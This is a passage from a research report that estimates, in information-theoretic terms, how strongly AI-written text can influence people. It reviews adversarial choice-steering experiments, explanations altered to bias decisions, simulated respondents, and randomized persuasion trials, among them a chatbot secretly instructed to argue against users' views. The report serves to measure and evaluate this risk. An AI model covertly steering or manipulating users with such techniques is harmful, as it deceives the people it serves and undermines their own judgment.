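In the main experiment of *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020, PNAS), people made 100 choices between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a happy or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, a computer system decided which squares would pay. The system was designed to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. People who chose at random would pick the target half the time.

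First, a recurrent network learned to predict the choices of 484 people who had done the task with ordinary reward schedules. A second system then learned by trial and error to steer this network, now held fixed, toward the target. Finally, the second system assigned rewards to 157 new people as they did the task, adjusting to their choices along the way. The network chose the target in 76.4% of trials, and the 157 people chose it in 70%.

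The experiment used two possible targets, left and right. If the AI picks each target half the time and is equally successful with both, each choice provides 1 − h(p) bits of information about the target, where p is the share of choices that match the target. This gives 0.212 bits per trial for the network's predictions and 0.119 for people's actual choices. The network overestimated p by only 6.4 percentage points, but this overstated the information by nearly 80%.

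These values can't be added up over the trials. The AI picks the target once, before the task begins, so all 100 choices together can carry at most 1 bit about it, not the 11.9 bits you would get by multiplying 0.119 by 100. The choices aren't independent, because someone who settles on the wrong square tends to stay there. If they were, the total would be very close to 1 bit. Calculating the real total would require each person's full sequence of choices. A system that could aim for many different patterns of choices might convey more.

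Dezfouli and colleagues also built a steering system for simulated Q-learners and tried each system on the other's subjects. The conversion to bits makes the same assumptions as before:

| Steering system built for | Tested on | Target chosen | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% | 0.212 |
| Network fitted to people | 157 new people | 70% | 0.119 |
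| Network fitted to people | Q-learners | 55.2% | 0.008 |
| Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% | 0.164 |
| Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% | 0.019 |

The last two rows show how trusting the wrong model can mislead an analyst. The strategy designed for the Q-learning model gets 0.164 bits per trial from that model, but only 0.019 from the network that imitates people. A better strategy gets 0.212 bits from the same network, so the analyst would also be wrong to conclude from the low result that people are hard to steer. However, the Q-learners' parameters came from earlier work and were not fitted to these people, so a fitted Q-learning model might have done better.

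The network overestimated how well the steering would work on people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this may be because the 157 people differed from the 484. They also warn that steering pushes the network into situations its training data didn't cover, where its predictions are less reliable. To limit this, they kept the network small, with 10 units in the one fitted to people. Another likely cause is that the steering system learned whatever worked best on the network, including anything that worked only because the network's predictions were wrong. The size of the overestimate is specific to this task, but some overestimate is to be expected whenever a system is trained against a model and the same model is used to predict the result.

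Two further experiments tested the method on other kinds of decisions. In one, people had to press a key in response to a common signal but not a rare one. A system used a network fitted to 770 people to rearrange the order of the signals, and 139 new people made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The system couldn't see how anyone was responding, so it resembles an AI that sends the same text to everyone.

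The other experiment was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round, a person could entrust money to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people and used it to train two artificial partners. One learned to earn as much as possible, and the other learned to make both sides' earnings equal. The first then played with 209 people and the second with 155. With people, each partner achieved its goal significantly better than one that repaid at random, though slightly less well than it had with the network. A fitted response model can therefore be used for a helpful aim as well as a selfish one.

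### The Choice Engineering Competition

The task with the two squares came from a competition to find out whether mathematical models or psychological intuition steer people's choices better. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit reward schedules under the same rules, with 25 rewards assigned to each side over 100 choices. Entrants could fix the whole schedule in advance or submit a program that adapted to each person's choices. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the rules, too many to test on people, so entrants needed a model or intuition to choose among them.

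Dan and Loewenstein first used simulations to show that steering choices depends on having the right model of the chooser. Q-learners chose the target 64% of the time under a fixed schedule designed for Q-learning. A perhaps more intuitive schedule, with all the target's rewards first and the other side's last, achieved 55%, and one designed for a different model of choice achieved only 53%. Adaptive programs reached 70% with the right model and 52% with the wrong one.

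Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that the most successful entries in a competition were those based on quantitative models. The organizers recruited 3,521 people online and assigned each to a single entry, with more people assigned to the entries that were doing well.

However, the program with the highest score in the competition was based on a qualitative idea. Its designers reasoned that people like regular patterns and will stay with an option whose rewards seem predictable (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*). The 262 people assigned to the program's two nearly identical versions chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. They won no more rewards than they would have by choosing at random.

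The two papers may describe different halves of the competition. An earlier preprint by the organizers covered the fixed schedules, and their conclusion may rest mainly on those. Even among fixed schedules, the margin was small. *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account of its work, reports that the team's best fixed schedule used intuitive rules, reached about 64%, and was not significantly different from the winning one. So the competition gives no clear reason to prefer models to intuition when looking for ways to steer people.

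By the same conversion as before, 69.8% is 0.116 bits per choice, and 64% is 0.057 bits. The program built on intuition did about as well as the steering system of Dezfouli and colleagues, which reached 70% under the same rules but with different participants. Each result is a lower bound on what a steering system could achieve in this task.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that current reinforcement-learning models can't account for how regular patterns influence choices. A recurrent network could in principle learn this influence, but only if the schedules in its training data contained such patterns. An analyst who uses a fitted model to search for influential messages should therefore also test messages that persuasion practitioners recommend, since these may exploit an effect the model leaves out.

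### Recommendations and explanations

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) predicts how people respond to an AI's recommendation and the explanation that comes with it, which are closer to text than rewards are. The study used four yes/no tasks, in which people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. An AI recommended an answer and explained it with scores for how much each feature or word had counted.

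Between 42 and 80 people per task made 15 decisions each, and Li and Yin trained a small neural network to predict these decisions from the case, the recommendation and the scores. Its accuracy on held-out data ranged from 65% on the biased-text task to 79% on the reoffending task. Li and Yin then used the network to find scores that would push people toward a chosen answer. They left the recommendation unchanged and required the new scores to support it.

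In the final experiments, 1,189 people saw either altered scores or scores from one of two standard explanation methods. Scores altered to make people's errors fall more heavily on one group, such as women in the income task, made decisions significantly less fair by one of two measures in three of the four tasks. The effect in the fourth task, which used toxic texts, was marginally significant. Scores altered to help people judge when to trust the AI made decisions significantly more accurate in every task except toxic texts, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

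People rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones, and Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice the manipulation. But people were not asked whether anything looked altered, so those looking for manipulation might have found more of it.

People's decisions changed while the recommendation stayed the same, so an estimate of capacity that groups messages by what they recommend would miss this influence. The published results are harder to convert into bits than those of Dezfouli and colleagues, because differences in fairness and accuracy don't determine the probability of each answer after each explanation.

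The fitted network's accuracy is also weak evidence that it would estimate capacity well. If people nearly always follow the recommendation, a model that always predicts they will follow it will be very accurate, but it will predict that the explanation has no influence. The capacity estimate depends on how far the predicted probabilities move when only the message changes, and its accuracy depends on whether people's choices move as far.

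### From features to open text

Researchers must turn the message into numbers before any of these models can use it. The networks of Cao and colleagues take in codes for the features of a task, not the words and pictures that participants saw. For their two text tasks, Li and Yin used a language model to encode the passage that people were judging, but the AI's explanation was still a list of scores. Restricting the input in this way leaves a model much less to learn, which helps it learn from a few hundred people.

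To use this approach for a chatbot, an analyst would have to code each reply by a few features, such as what it recommends, how confident it sounds and how well earlier advice turned out. Two replies with the same codes get the same prediction, even if one is a dull summary and the other a moving story, so the model can't account for persuasive features that nobody thought to code. Centaur, a language model trained on written accounts of psychology experiments and people's choices in them, can process the wording directly.

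## Language models that stand in for recipients

Ordinary language models can also process a message's wording directly. In silicon sampling, researchers instruct a model to answer as a particular person would and treat its answers as data about people. The method is cheap, works for any text, and is fairly good at predicting which of two messages will have the larger effect. It is much worse at predicting how large the effects are, and the simulated people agree with one another far more than real people do.

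### From prompts to probabilities

An analyst who wants a response model can follow these steps:

1. Draw a set of people at random from a census or survey and write a short description of each, such as age, education, party and home region.
2. Give the language model one description, one of the AI's messages, and a question about what this person would now do.
3. Record the answer, then repeat with every description and every message.
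4. For each message, count how often each answer came up. These shares are the estimates of p(a | m, s).

Suppose the analyst does this with 1,000 descriptions and two messages, and the model's output is that the person would act in 550 cases after message 1 and 450 after message 2. These counts give the probabilities in the opening example, 0.55 and 0.45, and the analyst calculates the capacity from them as before. If the AI will know each recipient's party, the analyst counts each party separately, and otherwise pools them. The table covers only the first factor of the response model. At best, it predicts what people would report in a survey, which may differ from what they do.

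With 1,000 answers per message, chance moves each share by about 1.6 percentage points. More answers would reduce this variation, but they wouldn't make the model more like people. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 258 cognitive-science experiments to 50 language models and compared the models' average answers with those of the original participants. When they varied the number of answers Gemma 4 26B gave to each question from 5 to 50, its fit to the human averages (R², the squared correlation) stayed at 0.48 or 0.49.

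The best model reached an R² of 0.59 on text experiments, while the corrected agreement between two halves of the human participants was 0.93. Noise in the human data doesn't explain the difference. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Predicted effects and real ones

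An estimate of influence depends less on average answers than on how much they change with the message. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest test of whether a model can predict that change. It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. GPT-4 simulated a sample of Americans in each condition, and the predicted effect was the difference in its average answers across conditions.

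GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They remained accurate for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so it can't simply have memorized the results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on an earlier version of the archive, put the correlation at 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies.

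Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be far off in size. Predicted effects of 2, 4 and 8 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 4 points, and GPT-4 made roughly this mistake. Bickley, who works on economics at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. The working paper had estimated that each predicted effect should be multiplied by 0.56 to correct it.

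Halving the simulated effects is a correction based on an average over American survey experiments, with GPT-4 as the simulator. It may not hold for another model, another country or a long conversation. Even within the archive, the right correction presumably varied from one experiment to the next.

The strong correlation may also overstate how well the method works. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Estimating a text channel's capacity is more like a megastudy than like the main archive, because the analyst must compare many messages aimed at the same outcome, and the differences between them are often small.

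Models newer than GPT-4 still have the problem. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash simulate the participants in 15 experiments from psychology and management research. All three exaggerated the standardized effects, mainly because their simulated participants hardly differed from one another.

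### Variance collapse

Researchers call this tendency variance collapse. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, and real people's answers have a standard deviation of 25. The standardized effect (Cohen's d) is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or 5/25 = 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone guessing from a single answer whether the person read the message will be right about 54% of the time.

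If the simulated people have exactly the right averages but a standard deviation of only 2.5, Cohen's d becomes 2, and the same guess is right about 84% of the time. The simulation then predicts the average effect perfectly but greatly overstates the message's influence on any one person.

When Wu and colleagues put the same question to a model repeatedly, its answers varied less than those of human participants: GPT-5.2's showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%. The prompt was identical each time, so the model had no cue to answer as a different person.

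Giving a model information about the person seems to restore some of the spread. *BEHAVIORBENCH* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality questionnaires. In eight of the nine tasks where it measured spread, the prompt included something about the individual, such as their age or earlier choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 70% of the human standard deviation, and five other general-purpose models reached 53% to 63%. But the tasks also differ from those in CogGym, so the added information may not account for the whole improvement.

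Part of the remaining shortfall in variation comes from predicting each person's answer as accurately as possible. When a model has little information about a person, its best single prediction is the typical answer, so its predictions vary less than people's actual answers. A response model needs to produce answers that vary as much as people's do, even if each one is then a less accurate prediction for the individual.

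Language models prompted with short descriptions of people leave out most of the variation in those people's answers. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models with 843 Americans who had answered questions about affordable housing near their homes. The prompts gave the simulated person's party and whether they rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright. Within groups that shared these attributes, Qwen 2.5 14B's answers typically had about a tenth of the variance of the human answers. Republican renters presumably disagree about housing for many reasons that these two attributes don't capture.

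The usual explanation for variance collapse is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Developers reward the model for answers that human raters prefer. If 60% of people would answer "agree" and 40% "disagree", and raters slightly prefer "agree", then a model that always answers "agree" earns the highest reward. Developers limit how far this training can move the model, which may be why the collapse is usually partial. Ye and colleagues started from a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and favor this explanation because all three frontier models made larger errors than it did.

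That comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the four models differ in many other ways. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using raw and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 in six sizes. The models played a game in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. Instruction tuning changed the average first-round contribution but had no detectable effect on the spread. These are small, older models, and heavier preference training may well have a larger effect, but the result is a reason to doubt that this training explains everything.

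### Restoring the spread

The simplest remedy is to raise the model's sampling temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. Although Teo found that this widened the spread of the models' contributions, random noise lacks the structure of human variety.

Teo's other game shows this structure. Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Some people expect an average of 50 and pick 33, while others expect everyone to do that and pick 22. Raising the temperature can scatter a model's guesses around one number, but it doesn't produce distinct groups who reason to different depths. An AI could learn which group a person belongs to and write accordingly, so a response model that replaces these groups with noise leaves out a way the AI could influence people.

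Another approach is to ask for the whole distribution of answers. Wu and colleagues asked models to estimate what share of a group of people would give each answer, instead of answering as one participant. They scored the results by their distance from the human distribution, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. On text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median distance was 0.29 with repeated sampling and 0.11 when it estimated the distribution directly. Repeated sampling did about as well as a guess that spreads people evenly over all the options, which scores 0.28 on average. The distance between two halves of the human sample is 0.05.

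Asking for the distribution also takes fewer requests, since one per message and type of recipient can replace hundreds. But it produces no individuals, so the analyst can't see how one person's answers fit together or follow someone through a conversation. It is also unclear how well this method estimates differences between messages. Wu and colleagues scored each distribution separately, and a model could come close on every one while missing a small shift between messages.

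A more thorough remedy is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on human data. Huang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, using 649,394 examples, mostly from games and questionnaires. Training improved the models' predictions of how answers are distributed by 46% to 63%, but their predictions for individuals by only 4% to 12%.

Centaur, a fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, shows the same imbalance. It comes close to matching the spread of human answers but is not especially good at predicting the typical answer. On BehaviorBench, its answers had 93% of the human standard deviation, and it ranked 2nd of 20 models for predicting distributions but 18th for predicting individuals. Its averages were off by 0.38 human standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for Claude Opus 5. In CogGym, its fit to human averages on text experiments was 0.42, below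 the 0.48 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 of the same size.

### Chiron

Ye and colleagues built a model called Chiron to get both the averages and the spread right. Their main obstacle was that published experiments usually report only averages, standard deviations and effects, not each participant's answers. The team therefore had several language models generate candidate answers. They then selected a group of simulated respondents for each condition and changed as few answers as possible to make the group match the published figures. This produced 23,191 artificial respondents for 63 experiments.

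They then trained Chiron to predict these answers. Everyone in a condition shares the same prompt but may give a different answer, and this is what counters the collapse. If 60% of the respondents agree and 40% disagree, the training minimizes

−0.6 log p(agree) − 0.4 log p(disagree).

The penalty is smallest when p(agree) is exactly 0.6. It would be infinite for a model that always agreed, whereas preference training could give the same behavior the highest reward.

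Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with the three frontier models and the unmodified Qwen model on 15 experiments that they had left out of the training:

| Measure | Chiron | Four general models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in Cohen's d | 0.224 | 0.798–3.895 |
| Correlation with real effect sizes | 0.873 | 0.540–0.703 |
| Effects with the right direction | 90.5% | 78.6–83.3% |
| Significant human effects that the model also found significant | 20 | 29–31 |
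| Nonsignificant human effects that the model also found nonsignificant | 14 | 2–5 |

The frontier models' average errors in Cohen's d ranged from 1.254 to 3.895. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect, so these errors were bigger than nearly any effect a message is likely to have. But the averages cover only 25 effects from eight studies, and a few comparisons in which the simulated people were almost unanimous could account for much of the error. In one pair of conditions, every simulated participant from a given frontier model gave the same answer. The errors may be less extreme when measured in points on the answer scale.

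Chiron is a large improvement, but its average error of 0.224 is about the size of the effect in the example above, where a message moved support from 50 to 55. It also missed more real effects than the other models did, so replacing a frontier model with Chiron could lead to understating influence instead of overstating it. Its training experiments use short written scenarios with fixed answer options, and Ye and colleagues leave open-ended dialogue to future work.

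### Predicting who responds to what

Simulations are worse at predicting how effects differ between groups than at predicting overall averages. An analyst needs to know those differences to estimate how much an AI could achieve by tailoring its messages to each recipient. Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and, according to *The AI interviewer*, recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* paper GPT-4's accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

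The housing study by Cai and colleagues shows how a nearly correct average can hide errors about groups. People supported a proposed development less when it was an eighth of a mile from their home than when it was two miles away, and the drop was 0.285 points larger for homeowners than for renters on a four-point scale. Of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to reproducing this gap, at 0.242 points. But it underestimated the gap among Republicans and overestimated it among Independents, and these errors partly cancelled out. An AI that used this model to tailor messages by party would rely on wrong figures, as would an analyst estimating how much the tailoring could achieve.

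Qwen's result also depended on details of the prompt. Asking about the nearby development first shifted the difference between owners and renters by 0.367 points, which is more than the human difference. In a separate test of three models, asking the models to explain briefly before answering changed between 20.6% and 35.3% of the answers. An analyst who tried only one version of the prompt would not know how much the estimate changes with the prompt.

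More information about each person improves a model's predictions, up to a point. In BehaviorBench, GPT 5.6 Sol correctly predicted 32.4% of people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their demographics, and 48.0% when it also had their answers to all the other questions. Some researchers build "digital twins", which simulate specific real people from detailed records about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares such twins with their human counterparts in preregistered studies and identifies five systematic distortions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a new study that also found that the twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they represent.

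### Simulated recipients in conversation

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, where a person reads something once and picks an answer. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) studies persuasion directly by comparing models' judgments with whether real readers changed their minds after a single argument. It also varies whether the model answers as the reader or as an observer of the reader. People tend to believe that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves (the third-person effect), so the two wordings might well produce different answers. Anyone building a response model must make the same choice between "you are this person" and "how would this person react?"

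For longer exchanges, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) combines an experiment with a simulator. In the experiment, which had 171 participants, people who discussed a disputed proposition with a language model, in writing or by voice, changed their views significantly more than a control group who talked about something else. The simulator explicitly records the simulated person's beliefs as probabilities. At each turn, it breaks the persuader's message into separate claims and updates those probabilities before writing a reply.

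This design makes capacity easier to calculate because the analyst can read the beliefs directly instead of inferring them from the wording of a reply. If the beliefs take a limited number of values and each update follows a fixed rule, the simulated person is a unifilar channel, whose capacity can be calculated with standard methods. The accuracy of the result depends on whether real people update their beliefs in the same way.

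An ordinary chatbot that plays a person tends to be too agreeable. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with human ones, the simulated customers were more polite, uniform and cooperative. Chatbots playing people may also fail to learn from experience. In Teo's ten-round shared-pot game, people typically contribute about half their money at first, then less as they see what others do. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the model's size, and didn't drop even when the prompt announced the final round. If simulated recipients respond as little to how an adviser has treated them, they might keep trusting it after its advice has repeatedly failed, when real people would stop listening.

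Models sometimes refuse to simulate recipients. When Ye and colleagues simulated 4,277 participants in the 15 experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 98 requests. GPT-6 Sol refused 60 requests to predict what an individual would answer and another 127 to infer someone's psychological traits from their writing. If a person declines to answer, the response model should record it, because declining is a possible response, but a model's refusal reflects its developer's rules and gives no information about the recipient.

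Dropping the refusals is safe only if they are rare or unrelated to the answers. Suppose the model refuses for 10 of 100 descriptions, and 45 of the other 90 people would act. The share who act could then be anything from 45% to 55%, a range as wide as the gap between the two messages in the opening example. Cai and colleagues found that some models failed to give valid answers more often for some identities than for others, which made certain comparisons between groups impossible. In a study of influence, models are most likely to refuse when the text is manipulative or harmful, which is also when an estimate matters most.

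### The case for using simulations anyway

One argument for simulation is that there are far more possible messages than anyone could test on people. For a yes/no outcome, only the messages that make a yes most and least likely matter, so the analyst just needs to rank the messages, which is what simulations do best. Even the general models in the Chiron study predicted the right direction for about four effects in five. *The AI interviewer* also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which language models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. An analyst could simulate responses to thousands of messages in an afternoon and test only the most promising messages on people.

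Even if the ranking is broadly right, the simulated effects of the winning messages will tend to be too large, as with the steering system of Dezfouli and colleagues. Bickley reports that in the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing participants with simulations unreliable and mainly studies ways of combining the two.

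Simulation also offers a way to test potentially harmful texts that would be hard to justify showing to people. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts that would make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that the same ability could help someone choose the most damaging message from an existing set, even if the model refuses to write one, and argues for safeguards against this use.

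The analyst can't test harmful texts on people to check the simulated effects. The best substitute is probably to measure the simulator's error on harmless messages about similar subjects and assume the error is about the same for harmful ones. That assumption could easily fail, because developers train models to treat harmful text differently, and this may change how the models simulate its readers.

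## Randomized trials and panels of real recipients

Researchers can use data on real people to check a simulation or replace it, but the data must show what effect the messages have. Logs of ordinary use seldom do. An AI's messages depend partly on the information it has about the user, and the same facts affect what the user does next. Messages and actions can therefore be correlated even if the messages have no effect. Randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning the text at random. Panels measure the same people repeatedly, which shows how long an effect lasts and whether it changes as people keep using the AI.

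### Influence that exists only in the logs

Suppose half of an AI's users lean toward acting and half lean against it. The AI echoes each user's leaning 90% of the time and recommends the opposite otherwise. Everyone then does what they were going to do anyway. Out of 1,000 users, the AI advises 500 to act, and 450 of them do. It advises the other 500 not to act, and only 50 of them do. Going by the logs, the probability of acting is 0.9 after one message and 0.1 after the other, and the mutual information is

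I(M; A) = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits.

That is more than 70 times the figure for the recipient in the opening example, but the true capacity is 0 because the same people would have acted no matter what the AI wrote.

The error comes from the mix of people behind each message. Let ℓ be the user's leaning, and let do(m) mean that someone sets the message to m regardless of the user. Then

p(a | m) = Σ p(ℓ | m) · p(a | m, ℓ),

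p(a | do(m)) = Σ p(ℓ) · p(a | m, ℓ).

The formulas differ only in their weights. Among users whom the AI advised to act, 90% already leaned toward acting, so the first formula gives 0.9. In the whole population, half did, so the second gives 0.5 for either message. Empowerment uses the second kind, which Salge and colleagues take from Ay and Polani's 2008 measure of causal information flow. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) expresses that measure as a mutual information with every outcome probability conditioned on an intervention.

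Real influence can also be missing from logs. Suppose half of users are eager and act with probability 0.6 if the AI urges them to and 0.5 if it doesn't, while the other half are reluctant and act with probability 0.5 if urged and 0.4 if not. If the AI urges only the reluctant users, everyone acts with probability 0.5 and the logs show 0 bits of influence. Urging a random half of all users would show that the message raises the average probability from 0.45 to 0.55, which gives a capacity of 0.0072 bits.

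An analyst who knows the users' leanings can correct both errors by comparing only users who lean the same way. In principle, complete logs allow this, because a text-only AI's reply depends only on its input and on random sampling. But nearly every conversation is unique, so the analyst has to summarize the inputs before comparing them, and the summary may omit the clue the AI reacted to.

Directed information, the measure that separates the AI's influence from the person's in a conversation, doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Tsur and colleagues show that the average gap between observing messages and setting them equals the information that flows from the replies back to the messages. Their result assumes that no hidden factor drives both the messages and the replies. If the AI in the example learned each user's leaning from a profile before the user wrote anything, the directed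 information would still be 0.53 bits.

### What random assignment fixes

If a coin toss picks the message, each message goes to the same mix of people, apart from chance. Then p(ℓ | m) equals p(ℓ), and the two formulas agree even if the analyst doesn't know the leanings. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. Automated tests can find persuasive arguments in an AI's replies, but the arguments' effect depends on the reader and the context, so Gausen considers randomized trials the gold standard.

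Trials usually randomize the AI's instructions rather than its exact words, so they measure the channel from instruction to outcome and leave out whatever the AI could achieve by choosing different words under the same instruction. Differences between conversations in the same group are not randomized, because people shape their own conversations. For example, if people who received more advice also followed more of it, this may be because motivated people asked for more.

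The choice of comparison also affects the estimate. Suppose arguing for an action raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.55, and arguing against it lowers the probability to 0.45. Comparing the first argument with a neutral chat shows a gap of 5 points, which gives a capacity of 0.0018 bits. But the AI could also send the second argument, so the full gap is 10 points and the capacity is 0.0072 bits, four times as much. Most persuasion trials use a neutral chat as the comparison, so they miss part of the range over which the AI could move people.

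### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 13-point effect on British policy opinions appears earlier in this report, ran four experiments with 6,923 recipients. They randomly assigned each recipient to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

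Ordinary crowd workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3, and AI by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Then 43 of the debaters practiced against the same AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI's, and the improvement over their first attempt was not statistically significant.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its effect dropped from about 14 points to 10, level with the coached debaters. If the spread of opinions stays the same, this drop roughly halves the bits. A developer could therefore reduce a text channel's capacity considerably by limiting how much the AI may write.

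The final experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus recipients chose to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

An earlier meta-analysis seems to contradict these results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations).

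The studies it covers used older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 estimates come from single written messages instead of conversations. An AI can't gain an advantage by writing more and faster when it sends only one message of limited length, so the experiment with the slowed-down AI would lead one to expect roughly a tie. The outcomes also ranged from quiz answers to ratings of how effective a message seemed. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the estimates, so the average of 0.02 doesn't describe any particular situation well.

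An average difference of zero between AI and humans is weak evidence about how much the AI can move opinions, because the difference would be zero whether both moved them by 10 points or neither moved them at all.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

The researchers in these experiments paid people to have the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

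The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Another 1,106 used an ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

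The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise index of three questions, the campaign's effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the conversation's was 0.36.

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen to create more openings.

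Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people the campaign reached, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. This calculation assumes that the secret instructions affected opinions only through those conversations. The covert conversations also contained less persuasive text, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

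In the covert group, 855 of the 903 people whose chatbot argued against basic income had supported it from the start. Anyone who had only that group's logs and compared these people with those whose chatbot argued for it would have wrongly concluded that arguments against basic income make people support it.

The 1-point effect comes from one deliberately restrained campaign. A more forceful AI might shift people more, but they could stop using it. Even this campaign made participants rate the chatbot as more biased and say they were less willing to keep using it, each by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, although their use didn't fall detectably during the eight weeks.

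An estimate for everyday use has to include how often the subject comes up. Because the AI can see whether it has come up, the analyst should calculate the capacity separately for conversations with and without the subject, then average. Suppose an open conversation moves a decision by 21 points, a capacity of about 0.032 bits, but only one user in ten ever raises the subject. The average capacity is then 0.0032 bits. Averaging the gap over all users first would give 2.1 points, or 0.0003 bits, about a tenth of the correct figure.

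### Opinions, hypothetical choices and actions

The basic income figures are survey answers, and people may not act on what they say in a survey. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

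Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither correlation was significant.

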